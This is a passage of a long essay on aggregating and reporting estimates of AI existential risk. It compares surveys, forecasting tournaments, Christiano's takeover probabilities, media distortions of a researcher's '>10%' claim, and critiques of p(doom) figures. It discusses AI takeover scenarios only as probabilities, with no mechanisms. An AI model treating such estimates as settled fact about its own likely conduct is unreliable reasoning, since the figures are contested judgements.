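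Low answers affect a product more than high ones. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% leaves the product unchanged. The geometric mean of the odds gives these small products a lot of influence. Across the 5,000 results, it was 1.6%, while the ordinary mean was about 9.7%.

Several commenters objected that 9.7% was the number to bet on. One pointed out that 7.6% of the simulated probabilities were above 35%. If this meant a 7.6% chance of living in a world that dangerous, such worlds alone would contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or 2.7%, to the overall risk, which is more than the headline figure. Another commenter, who worked for the foundation but had no part in judging the contest, noted that 9.7% would probably be too close to the Fund's own view to win a prize.

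The ordinary mean didn't need a simulation either, because the average of the products equals the product of the averages when the steps are independent. When a commenter asked the author to check this, multiplying the average answers to the six questions gave 9.74%. Uncertainty about the steps therefore lowers the geometric mean of the risk but not the ordinary mean.

The essay borrowed its method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why humans have seen no aliens. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the universe would contain ten billion alien civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but there is still a 50% chance that there are none, so it isn't surprising that we haven't seen any. The average is misleading here because it measures how many civilisations to expect, when the question is whether there are any. For AI, the question is how probable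 the catastrophe is, and the numbers being averaged are already probabilities. If a coin toss decided whether that probability was 3% or 33%, the overall probability would be 18%.

One commenter also disputed mixing answers from different people, using the example of Aida, who gives each of the six steps 10%, and Bjorn, who gives each 99%. Aida's total is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%, so someone who thought each equally likely to be right should say 47%. Mixing their answers at random creates people who are optimistic about some steps and pessimistic about others, and the mean falls to 2.6%. The geometric mean of the odds of their two totals is 0.4%. The author preferred 0.4%, because a simple mean barely distinguishes Aida's one in a million from 1%. But that difference hardly matters to someone buying the ticket, because it changes the price by less than a cent.

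In reply to other questions, the author calculated the result of keeping each respondent's six answers together. Answers from the same 42 people can therefore support at least five headline figures.

| How to combine the answers | Result |
|---|---|
| Mix people's answers, multiply, take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |
| Keep each person's answers together, multiply, take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
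| Mix people's answers, multiply, take the mean | 9.7% |
| Keep each person's answers together, multiply, take the mean | 17.3% |
| Take the geometric mean of odds for each question, then multiply | 18.7% |

The essay contrasted its 1.6% with the 18.7%, which it treated as the estimate of someone who ignored uncertainty. Both use the geometric mean of odds, but the 1.6% comes from averaging after multiplying and the 18.7% from averaging before. The 1.6% was also sensitive to a few respondents. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question raised it to about 7%.

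The author's main defence was that any single number hides the spread, and that safe and dangerous worlds call for different plans. Suppose a house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year, and a builder then says that houses wired by a certain electrician have a 50% chance and the others 1%. The owner should find out who did the wiring before buying expensive insurance. This is a good reason to study which world we are in, but until the owner knows who did the wiring, the insurance should still be priced for a 10% risk.

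The spread can also depend on how someone describes the same risk. One commenter pointed out that a 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball can come from many different pairs of urns. The next table shows both averages for three of the commenter's pairs.

| Which urn the ball comes from | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances of an urn with 9.9% dangerous balls and one with 10.1% | 10% | 10% |
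| Equal chances of an urn with 1% and one with 19% | 10% | 4.6% |
| A 90% chance of an urn with 0.1%, and a 10% chance of one with 99.1% | 10% | 0.3% |

A person about to draw one ball without knowing which urn it comes from faces the same danger each time. The mean also stays the same, while the geometric mean changes by a factor of about 30. So 1.6% could summarize how 42 people's answers vary, but it isn't the probability of catastrophe for someone who takes the simulation literally.

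### Medians and means in surveys

Survey reports usually give the median first. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) describes the best-known survey on AI risk, run by the research group AI Impacts. In autumn 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues responded, 15% of those invited. Different random groups got different questions about the worst outcomes.

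| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, because humans can't control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same as the first, but within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The long-run effect of human-level AI, assuming it exists, is extremely bad, for example extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

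A reporter could truthfully write that the typical AI researcher gives a 5% chance of disaster, or that AI researchers give 16% on average. The 5% is the median, the answer of the researcher in the middle, and the 16% is the mean, which is higher because a minority gave very high answers. A reader who thought each respondent equally likely to be right would adopt the mean, but few readers would think that after considering how the respondents differ.

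In the table, the median and mean are also both higher for extinction from losing control of AI than for extinction from AI in general. This is a contradiction, because losing control is only one way that AI could cause extinction. No individual contradicted themselves, since nobody saw more than one of the three extinction questions. Mentioning a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

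Grace and colleagues found a much larger inconsistency in the answers to their questions about dates. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead of every task, they gave the same chance by 2116. An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Each date also depends on how the analyst fits a curve to each person's answers and combines the curves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement.

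Another option is to report the share of people who gave a figure above some threshold. In the AI Impacts survey, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question. Three quarters of a different group of forecasters, whom Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* loosely describes as junior AI professionals, gave more than 10%. Readers can easily mistake "half of researchers see at least a 10% risk" for "researchers see a 50% risk". This method also counts someone who says 10% the same as someone who says 90%.

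Newer surveys have asked smaller and more worried groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band and the mean was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend, and the question was worded slightly differently and offered bands instead of a blank space. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting for leaders in existential risk gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 from any cause, not just AI. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

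The midpoint of such a range would be a poor headline number because it depends only on the two most extreme estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and Yann LeCun at effectively zero. Their midpoint is about 50%, and it would be the same whatever everyone else thought.

### Two groups in one tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave its participants much longer to think, running from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists made predictions, explained them and tried to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament and offered payments for persuasive arguments and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts. The AI results, which Rose Hadshar wrote up with the institute, use stricter definitions than the AI Impacts survey.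 Extinction means AI reduces the human population below 5,000, and a catastrophe means it kills more than 10% of people within five years.

| Forecasters | Median for AI catastrophe by 2100 | Median for AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88) | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI specialists (30 for catastrophe, 29 for extinction) | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters best at predicting others' forecasts (16) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
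| AI specialists best at predicting others' forecasts (5) | 3% | 0.24% |

The specialists' median for extinction was eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that after months of argument neither side had materially changed the other's views. A single median for everyone would depend largely on how many people from each group had signed up, so the institute was right to report the groups separately.

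The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports median estimates of the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 of 6% among specialists and 1% among superforecasters. For a catastrophe, the medians were 20% and 9%. A newspaper could report a figure as low as 0.38% or as high as 20% from the same tournament, even without using the figures for the best predictors.

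The averaging rule also matters for forecasts of human extinction from AI. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Grilo (2024) converted such forecasts into yearly risks, leaving out seven that were exactly zero, and found a mean of 0.12%, a median of 0.013% and a geometric mean of 0.0055%. If those risks stayed constant for 78 years, they would add up to about 9%, 1% and 0.4%. But the 95th percentile of the forecasts was 489,000 times the 5th, so which forecasters a reader trusts can matter far more than which average the reader uses.

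In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared shorter-range forecasts on 38 of the 172 questions with the actual outcomes. Superforecasters and specialists had both underestimated AI progress. For example, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

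This is some reason to distrust superforecasters who relied on slow progress, but only a weak reason to prefer the specialists' higher figure for extinction. Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. That supports using medians to pool opinions on questions like these, but it is weaker support for using them on extinction, where a correct minority might be far above the median.

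### One in twenty, or one in fifteen million?

The format of a question can change the answer more than any of these rules can. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked members of the public how likely human extinction was by 2100. The median was 5%, or 1 in 20, among people who answered in percentages. Among people who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples of the probabilities of unlikely events, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*.

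This experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show how much each contributed. Percentages may lead people to think only of numbers from 1 to 99, while a list of rare events may lead them to think of something even rarer. An employee of the institute, commenting on its announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the specialists already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that even a thousandfold drop would be much smaller than the public's drop and would still transform the results.

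Neither a percentage nor a "1 in X" figure reveals the public's true credence. Someone who says 5% to one interviewer and 1 in 15 million to another may just mean "unlikely", without having a number in mind. An author can check their own estimate by writing it both ways. If 0.1% feels reassuringly low but 1 in 1,000 feels alarmingly high, the author is reacting to the format and needs to think more about the number.

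Survey reports can also change the meaning of an answer. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts what share of the panel would eventually say that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. It first presented the average answer, 23%, as the probability of that scenario. After criticism, it reworded the result in *Introducing LEAP* and the full report as a prediction about the panel. The predicted share and the probability can differ greatly. If every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would choose rapid progress, the average answer would be 23%, even if no expert thought there was any chance that most of the panel would choose it.

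### Paul Christiano's separate figures

Even one person using one format can have several correct answers to "What is your p(doom)?" In 2023, Paul Christiano published separate probabilities because people kept confusing them.

| Event | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| Any AI takeover, including one by later systems that AI builds | 22% |
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
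| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, from any cause | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

He used "powerful" to mean AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete. He reached the 46% by adding 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death from other causes (such as more destructive wars), and 15% for other permanent failures (such as a lasting dystopia). Readers who see the headline "46% chance of doom" could think he expects almost even odds of extinction. But a headline of 11% would omit outcomes in which most people survive but humanity has lost control of its future.

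The figures also have different time limits. The 22% includes takeovers "some day further down the line", although Christiano counts all of it in his 46% total for the first ten years after powerful AI. Because those ten years start when powerful AI arrives, the 46% isn't tied to a calendar date. Someone who accepted it and thought there was a 50% chance of powerful AI by 2040 would put the chance of AI arriving by then and catastrophe following within ten years at 23%.

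Christiano warned that his numbers were best guesses with "0.5 significant figures", and that on different days he might say 33%, 50% or 66% without having learned anything new. Only the 15% was closely related to his work, and he didn't recommend that anyone defer even to that. Quoting the 46% to the nearest percentage point implies more precision than he claimed, and rounding it to "about half" would do little harm compared with confusing it with the 11%.

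The tournament shows how much a condition can change an estimate. Among the superforecasters who answered a later survey, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%. Asked to assume that human-level AI had arrived by 2070, they gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200. Part of the increase may come from wording, since the later questions didn't specify that AI had to be the cause. Still, quoting the 3% without its date and assumption would make the forecasters' estimate seem 13 times as high.

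### What to state beside the number

An author who gives a single probability should also state the event, the date by which it would happen, any conditions assumed, and the rule that produced the number. Writing only "p(doom) = 8%" leaves out all four. The author with three models could instead write: "I think there is about an 8% chance that AI will kill more than 10% of people by 2100. I haven't assumed that advanced AI will arrive. The figure is the mean of three models' estimates, weighted by how likely I think each model is to be right."

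A writer who summarizes a group's answers in one number should name the group as well as the rule used to combine them. "The median answer from 1,321 AI researchers was 5%, with no time limit" is a little longer than "Experts say 5%", but it keeps readers from mistaking the figure for a mean, the view of superforecasters or a forecast about this century.

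## Is it more honest to give no number?

A label beside a probability helps only if other people repeat it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed his departing colleague Jacob Coxon by posting that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the probability at ">10% within the next decade". The post named an event and a period, which many p(doom) figures lack, but other writers soon changed nearly every part of the claim. Some critics thought Hubinger should never have given a number.

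### From "more than 10%" to "10%"

Maxwell (2026) quoted the whole post in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, but the headline gave a flat 10%, and the opening sentence added a condition Hubinger had not set, "without proper safeguards". The Slovenian magazine Monitor gave the same flat figure in *Anthropicov raziskovalec vidi 10-odstotno možnost, da nas bo umetna inteligenca pogubila* (2026). Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, wrote of a "non-zero chance". Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, introduced the story without a number, reporting that AI "could exterminate humanity within the decade". CBS News' headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), kept "more than 10%" but applied it to "could", so read literally, it gives the chance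 that extinction is possible.

Hubinger's post gave his estimate as ">10%", which excludes 10% itself. Someone who believes 12%, 30% or 70% could have written the same thing, and the flat "10%" in the headlines hides that. The headline writers therefore understated his estimate, probably without meaning to, even though many readers found the stories terrifying. The word "non-zero" can understate an estimate even more. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, is wary of using it on its own because people hear it as "very small", and his own estimate for the next hundred years is around 10%.

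Hubinger contributed to the problem by giving only a minimum, and Carlsmith's revised "more than 10%" was also only a minimum. A journalist who needs one figure will naturally use the only one in the sentence.

### A safety alarm or an advertisement?

According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Coxon's resignation post drew over 110 million views, and many people treated Hubinger's reply as either a public relations blunder or deliberate "fear marketing". Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, and Benthall (2026) also remarked on the timing in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*. The philosopher Michael LaBossiere (2026) suggested another commercial motive in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, arguing that frightening the government could lead to regulations that rich AI companies can afford and new competitors can't.

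Other people heard a plain safety warning. Axios compared it to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't know how to make it safe. The article explained that 10% can be shorthand inside an AI lab for enormous uncertainty about a technology with no precedent, but sounds like a failure rate to people outside.

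Coxon insisted that the fear was "not a marketing stunt". Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe, which is unlikely to attract investors but could help a campaign for regulation. People with nothing to sell provide better evidence that the worry is sincere. *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026) announced that 42 mathematicians had written to the society's president because they were very worried about the speed of AI development. Terence Tao, who published the announcement on his blog, supported the letter but was not eligible to sign it because he had worked with the AI industry. The letter shows that AI companies aren't the only ones worried, but it doesn't support a probability of 10% over 2% or 40%.

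### No past cases and no theory

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case against such figures in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They hold that a forecaster can convince a sceptic by counting past cases or by calculating from a reliable theory. Scientists can do both for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts, know roughly how frequency falls as size rises, and can work out how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. AI forecasters have neither past cases nor a reliable theory, so they have to rely on judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

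A comment on the online post *ai might kill everyone* shows how much the choice of past cases matters. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so the commenter calculated an extinction risk of about 1 in 100,000 over ten years, and guessed 1 in 10 million for humans. Hubinger's figure is at least a million times higher than that guess. The mammal rate is based on real data, but it doesn't include the risk from building machines that might become more intelligent than their builders.

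Scott Alexander's blog post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends giving probabilities to events that happen only once. Its example is Samotsvety, a team of forecasters who might give a 17% chance that a particular president will be impeached. Nobody can rerun that presidency a hundred times, but about 17% of the varied events to which the team assigns a 17% chance do happen, and a trader who relied on its numbers would do better than one who guessed. So a probability can be useful even when the event has no close precedent.

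Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree, but they object that nobody has shown this skill extends to predicting human extinction. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't start preparing for them. They also argue that a government that restricts people, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes them a justification they can examine. An official can't give one if the forecast rests only on a feeling.

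This is a good argument against basing a law solely on somebody's 10%, but a weaker one against publishing the 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor don't ask forecasters to stop publishing. They want each forecast to come with an explanation of the process and the evidence.

Refusing to estimate a risk doesn't make a policy neutral. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and a commenter asked how they could know this if the risk is so hard to estimate. They say they scrutinise high estimates more than low ones because people who want to limit freedom should carry the burden of proof. That is a reasonable political principle about who has to produce evidence, but it doesn't make a low probability more likely to be correct.

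They also used a number when they needed to be clear. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They replied that this was about a thousand times too high for them to comfortably call techno-optimism, which puts their limit near 0.015%. They cite Khan to show that people interpret the same number very differently. But everyone could tell what she believed from her 15%, while the word "optimist" alone would have misled them.

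Alexander's case also has a weak point, his claim that someone with no knowledge at all about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. That figure depends on how the person divides up the possibilities. Extinction gets 50% if the outcomes are extinction and survival, but a third if they are "everyone dies", "some people die" and "nobody dies". The podcast episode *69 contra scott alexander on probability* also objects to the 50%. Alexander's main argument doesn't depend on this claim, because everyone has some relevant knowledge, for instance that most technologies haven't destroyed the world.

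### Precision and authority

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She complained that the number sounds scientific although nobody has measured or calculated anything, and that people have to rely on the speaker's reputation instead of data. She quoted Hubinger's post exactly, but then restated it as "one in ten" and moved the deadline from 2036 to 2030. Geoffrey Hinton has made a similar criticism, which presumably applies to his own estimates too. Scribner quotes him telling CNN that people who give such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling".

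In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), the engineer Jake Gold worries most that the public will take "10%" from an alignment science lead such as Hubinger as an expert estimate, like one from an epidemiologist who has studied earlier outbreaks. Hubinger graduated in 2019, and no field has a record of predicting extinctions by AI. Gold thinks researchers should describe how things could go wrong without giving percentages.

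A good record on other questions may not earn a forecaster that authority, because a forecaster can overstate very small risks and still score almost as well as one who doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. One always gives the true probability of an event. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates every risk smaller than that. Each answers a separate set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, which scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead.

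That total is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and luck in the questions outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough. If all the questions concerned events with true probabilities below 1%, roughly 1,000 would be enough. So a test could identify someone who habitually exaggerates rare dangers, at least for dangers common enough to produce outcomes, but it couldn't show that the better forecaster was right about extinction.

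Alexander replies to the charge of false precision that a probability describes the balance between outcomes and isn't meant to show how much the speaker knows. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, and also for a coin you know is biased when you don't know which way. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports the number can ask.

He is right about what the number means, but a person reading a headline can't ask Hubinger questions. Axios's two audiences understood "10%" differently because the post didn't mention how little evidence there was. An author can fix this by adding a sentence such as "This is my personal judgement, I have no data on similar cases, and informed people's estimates differ by a factor of a hundred." Removing the number helps less, because "Anthropic's head of alignment science says AI could kill everyone" relies just as much on his authority and is harder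 to dispute than the version with a percentage.

### Gowers tries to work it out

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers explained that he had joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He described the debate as a series of layers, with the objections that immediately occur to people at the bottom, the standard answers above them, and replies to those answers above that. In January 2025 he told Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. He now considers his arguments from that conversation little more than bottom-layer ones.

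Gowers wrote that he was "far too uncertain" to persuade anyone of a particular position. His readers can check his arguments without having to trust his reputation, as Gold asks. But he still needed numbers to think about what to do. If mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, he reasoned, they would save over eight million lives on average, since 0.1% of about eight billion people is eight million. This works whether the risk falls from 30% to 29.9% or from 1% to 0.9%, so he could make the case for the work without choosing an overall figure. However, there are no past cases from which to estimate the 0.1 either. He also asked himself whether he could look his young grandson in the face if he came to believe in a 30% risk within five years and did little about it, a question that would hardly arise if the risk were 0.0001%.

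### What is it a probability of?

The complaint about undefined events is the easiest to accept. Scribner notes that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Benthall mocks the phrase "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", asking what else could be as bad.

The probability of a clearly defined event can still depend on an unstated condition. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid, whose chance of destroying humanity is lower if the estimate assumes that people will try to deflect it. Someone who read the lower figure and decided that deflection was unnecessary would be making a terrible mistake. It is hard even to describe a world in which nobody works on AI safety, because companies make their systems more controllable in order to sell them. Hubinger didn't say whether his figure allowed for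 future safety work, but Maxwell presented it as the risk "without proper safeguards."

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls that the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock dealt with vague experts by making them define the event, set a deadline and wait. This doesn't work when the event is everyone's death. Tetlock is now involved in a project in which AI forecasters also estimate the chance of smaller AI disasters, starting at a thousand deaths. People can check those forecasts, and the results may teach them something about the larger risks. The forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

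Extinction would include a billion deaths, so these forecasters must put extinction by 2036 below 5%, while Hubinger puts it above 10%. Readers can see from the numbers that they disagree by a factor of more than two. If Hubinger had written "a serious risk" and the project had reported "a low but real risk", readers could not tell whether they disagreed.

Harford's deeper objection is that an accurate forecast can be useless. A maker of mainframe computers once carefully predicted the world's demand for computing power, but didn't ask whether people would want it in mainframes, laptops or games consoles. Similarly, a government can't know from a 10% probability of disaster what to prepare for. It would need descriptions of how the disaster might unfold, and these would be more useful if each had a probability.

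### What readers hear in "unlikely"

In 2021, Carlsmith considered leaving out the numbers but decided that rough ones were preferable to a phrase like "significant risk", citing Toby Ord on the problems with vagueness. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in a million from asteroids and comets. The word "unlikely" would fit all three and hide the differences between them. Alexander makes the same point about space travel: people are "very unlikely" to reach Pluto by 2050, and also "very unlikely" to reach the Andromeda galaxy.

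In 1951, the office of Sherman Kent, an analyst at the US Central Intelligence Agency, reported that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65-35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, their odds ranged from 20-80 to 80-20. He later proposed a fixed scale for such phrases. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) reprints part of it, in which "probable" means 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certainly not" means 7%, give or take 5.

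The IPCC adopted a similar scale for its climate reports. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, "unlikely" means below 33% and "very unlikely" means below 10%. In 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested whether readers take the words that way. They gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each one conveyed. Some people saw only the words, others could also look at the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw the numerical range printed next to the word.

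Readers consistently took the terms to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, reading "very likely" as less likely and "very unlikely" as more likely. Their answers varied widely and were related to their politics and their existing views on climate change. Printing the numerical range beside the word brought the answers closer to the official meanings and to each other, and helped people tell the terms apart. In 2014, the same three researchers and Michael Smithson reported the same shift towards 50% in a study across 24 countries and 17 languages, where the printed ranges helped again.

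An author who wants to avoid alarm might call an 8% risk "very unlikely", which fits the IPCC's scale, but readers may come away with a higher figure than if they had seen "8%". Adam Harris and Adam Corner found in 2011 that people also attach higher probabilities to the same phrase when it describes a more severe event. Neither effect was measured with statements about human extinction, where either could be larger or smaller.

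Words can also change a decision without changing the probability people infer from them. In experiments by Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun (1999), people were much more willing to recommend a medical treatment when there was "some possibility" that it would help than when its success was "quite uncertain", although they took both phrases to mean about the same probability. An author could write that there is "some possibility" of catastrophe, or that catastrophe is "quite uncertain", and defend either phrase as accurate.

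### Giving less than a full number

Authors who distrust exact percentages can still give an order of magnitude, an interval with no central value, or a threshold that they think the risk exceeds. Each of these limits how far an author can shade an estimate without lying, though it leaves some room, and none of them would stop an author who is willing to lie.

| What the author publishes | Shading it prevents | Shading it leaves possible |
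|---|---|---|
| Words alone: "a serious risk" | Very little | Up or down, through the choice of word |
| Order of magnitude: "about one in ten" | Small adjustments that stay within the band | A small push across the edge of a band |
| Interval with no centre: "1% to 30%" | Moving the central figure | Stretching or trimming either end |
| Threshold the author chooses: "above 1%" | Shading up past the best estimate | Shading down, by choosing a low threshold |
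| Threshold the reader chooses | Most shading in either direction | A small push when the estimate is close to the threshold |

Words alone suit an author who has arguments but no stable credence, and the Center for AI Safety used them effectively in 2023. Its statement, as reported in Lajoie and Sridhar's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, called for treating extinction from AI as a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Narayanan and Kapoor disagreed with the statement but praised its bluntness. Someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 80% could both sign, which helped to gather signatures but hid how much the signatories disagreed.

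Ord treated his figures as orders of magnitude and warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. His figure for AI could therefore mean anything from about 3% to 30%. The author with three models, whose weighted mean was 8.2%, would also write "about one in ten", so changing the estimate to 6% or 12% would gain nothing. But the boundary between "one in ten" and "one in a hundred" is at about 3.2%, so an author who lowers an estimate from 3.5% to 3% makes the published risk look ten times smaller. The format also doesn't work for people who are very worried, because the next step up from one in ten is certainty.

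An interval with no centre is the most faithful report for an author who can't prefer one value to another, like the philosophers' committee whose members each hold a precise opinion. But readers may supply their own centre. The midpoint of 1% to 30% is 15.5%, nearly twice the mean that this author would give. And if a precaution is worth buying when the probability is above 6.7%, readers can't tell from an interval of 1% to 30% whether to buy it.

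Threshold statements answer that kind of question directly. A city that should act above 3.3% doesn't need to know whether the risk is 8% or 20%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses the Challenger disaster to defend a related principle, that even a modest probability warrants attention when the possible loss is enormous, and that rough, contested estimates are all anyone has to work with. The obvious objection is that this could justify any action to prevent a sufficiently terrible outcome, however improbable the outcome is. The paper replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. This assumes that the claims deserve some trust, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny. The threshold also depends on the action being considered, since a probability high enough to justify annual safety reports may be much too low to justify halting AI development.

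The threshold should therefore come from a decision. An author who picks it freely can set it far below their actual estimate without saying anything false. Shendruk's list of public estimates gives ">0%" for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which rules out only complete safety. Hubinger's 10% was far more informative, but he didn't tie it to a decision, so someone who would support drastic action only above 20% still couldn't tell whether he agreed with them. Authors have much less room to understate the risk if the people who have to decide choose the thresholds. Officials could ask whether the probability is above 1%, above 10% and above 30%, and learn roughly what the author's estimate is from three honest answers.

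They would also need to know what "above" means. The author with three models puts the overall risk at 8.2%, above the city's 3.3%, but gives only 55% weight to the models with a risk higher than 3.3% and 45% to the model that puts it at 1%. The overall estimate supports saying "I think the risk is above 3.3%", but "I'm confident that the risk is above 3.3%" would be an exaggeration. It would be clearer to write "My overall estimate is above 3.3%, but there is a 45% chance that the best model would put the risk below that."

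## How can an author report the whole range, and do readers understand it?

An author who knows which decision is at stake can say whether the risk is above the threshold for that decision. But most authors write for readers who face many different decisions, or none. They can help more of those readers by publishing the best estimate, both ends of the range and enough of the calculation for someone else to redo it.

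### Seven steps

1. Define the event and the date, and state any conditions, such as whether the estimate assumes that advanced AI arrives.
2. Write down a best estimate before thinking about readers, and date the note. Carlsmith's estimate moved between about 1% and 10% with his mood, so it helps to repeat this on several days and keep all the answers.
3. List the defensible models, with the result and weight of each. Add how far each result moves when its inputs change.
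4. Say how the headline came out of that list, for example as a weighted mean.
5. Disclose any later change to the first estimate, with its direction, size and reason.
6. Put any planning value on a separate line, and name the people and the decision it is for.
7. Say what evidence would move the figure, and roughly how far.

A dishonest author can defeat this procedure by writing down a convenient number at the second step. It is more useful to an honest author whose estimate might drift. If the author wrote 10% in the dated note and 4% in the draft, they have to find a reason for the difference, and "10% sounded alarmist" will look like a poor one once it is written down.

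Bias can also enter at the third step, because the author decides which models to list. It helps to name the rejected models and give a reason for each. A report on the Space Shuttle could have listed NASA management's estimate of 1 in 100,000 as rejected, with Feynman's objection to it.

### The three-model estimate, written out

The author with three models could open with "I think there is about an 8% chance that AI will kill more than 10% of people by the end of 2100, although my models give figures from 1% to 30%." The details could follow in a table. Its entries are invented but consistent with the weights used so far.

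| Item | What the author writes |
|---|---|
| Event and date | AI kills more than 10% of the people alive, within some five-year period ending by 31 December 2100. Deaths from deliberate misuse count. I haven't assumed that advanced AI will arrive. |
| First estimate | About 10%. I wrote this down on 1 October, before speaking to colleagues or planning to publish. |
| Models | Safeguards fail one at a time: 1%, weight 45%. Some safeguards share weaknesses: 5%, weight 35%. One flaw can defeat them all: 30%, weight 20%. Changing the inputs moves the middle model's result between 3% and 8%. |
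| Rule | The mean of the three results by weight is 8.2%, which I have rounded to 8%. |
| Changes | Down by about two points. Colleagues who know the safeguards better than I do persuaded me to cut the last model's weight from 25% to 20% and raise the first's from 40% to 45%. I made no change because of how readers might react. |
| Planning value | 15%, only for the emergency agency that asked for this estimate and only for deciding how much food to store. Its figure for losses leaves out deaths from later shortages. |
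| What would move it | If one flaw defeats several safeguards in a serious incident by the end of 2030, I will go up to about 17%. If that doesn't happen, I will go down to between 5% and 6%. |

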